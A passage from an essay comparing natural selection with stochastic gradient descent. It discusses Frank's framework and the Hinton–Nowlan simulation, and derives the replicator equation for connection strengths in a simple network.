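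A population can thus assign credit to single genes, but only if their combinations vary, and recombination helps to supply that variation. In Frank's formula, the force f is the same in both populations, and only the metric M differs, because the covariance between the two variants is high in one and zero in the other. Backpropagation, the standard way of calculating gradients in a neural network, gives a separate slope for every weight without comparing the network to others that have different combinations of weights.

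Finally, organisms and networks pass on different things. Each step of SGD starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so the network keeps what it has learned, whereas most of what an animal learns does not enter its genes. Frank describes a classic simulation by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan that shows how learning can still help evolution. In Frank's simplified version, each genome is a string of 20 binary digits, and only one string out of about a million has any advantage. Evolution without learning has almost no chance of finding it. With learning, each individual makes random changes to a temporary copy of its string during its life. Individuals that start closer to the target are more likely to hit it and leave more offspring, which inherit the original string. Selection can therefore move the population toward the target gradually, when it could otherwise favor only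 an exact match.

Engineers have built the same arrangement with SGD as the learning process. Each network in a population trains for a fixed number of steps, and the next generation inherits only the starting weights and settings of the best performers. Selection finds starting points from which training can reach good solutions.

### Selection among the parts of a network

Unifiers can reply that these differences matter only for some questions. For example, the search mechanism may hardly affect which solutions are typical, as Mingard and colleagues' comparison of training with the evolution of RNA molecules suggests. This is a good point, but it would apply equally to guess and check, and an explanation that works for any search method cannot show that two search methods are the same.

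A stronger reply looks for the population inside the network. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the strength vᵢ of each connection is a product of two weights, uᵢwᵢ, as in the earlier model that SGD collapsed onto a line. If the two weights start equal and positive, full-batch gradient descent keeps them equal. With very small steps, the strength then changes at the rate

dvᵢ/dt = 2vᵢgᵢ,

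where gᵢ is the downhill slope of the loss with respect to vᵢ, and the unit of time absorbs the learning rate. Let sᵢ be the connection's share of the total strength, and ḡ the average slope weighted by these shares. Then

dsᵢ/dt = 2sᵢ(gᵢ − ḡ).

This is the continuous replicator equation, with 2gᵢ as the fitness of a connection. A connection with a strength of zero stays at zero, just as a type absent from a population stays absent. Mini-batches keep this form because they only replace each slope with a noisy estimate.

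This match avoids the ambiguity in the argument that selection and SGD are both Bayesian, because on both sides the distribution consists of shares at one moment and the equation describes how those shares change. The match also meets the objection that SGD has no standing variation, since the connections within a single network differ and compete to reduce the same loss. Frank's framework includes a general version of this idea, mirror descent, which takes its steps in transformed coordinates.

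The match is exact only for this simple design. Real networks have positive and negative weights and many layers, and their outputs depend on the total strength of the connections as well as on their shares. The slope for one connection also depends on the strengths of all the others, which makes fitness frequency-dependent and weakens the Bayesian interpretation. Nor does obeying the replicator equation show that anything is being copied, since the isotopes obey it too. The connections grow and shrink, but they do not copy themselves, and no new ones appear. To show a shared mode of learning, a unifier would have to find something in trained networks that copies itself with variation, and show that training works less well without it.
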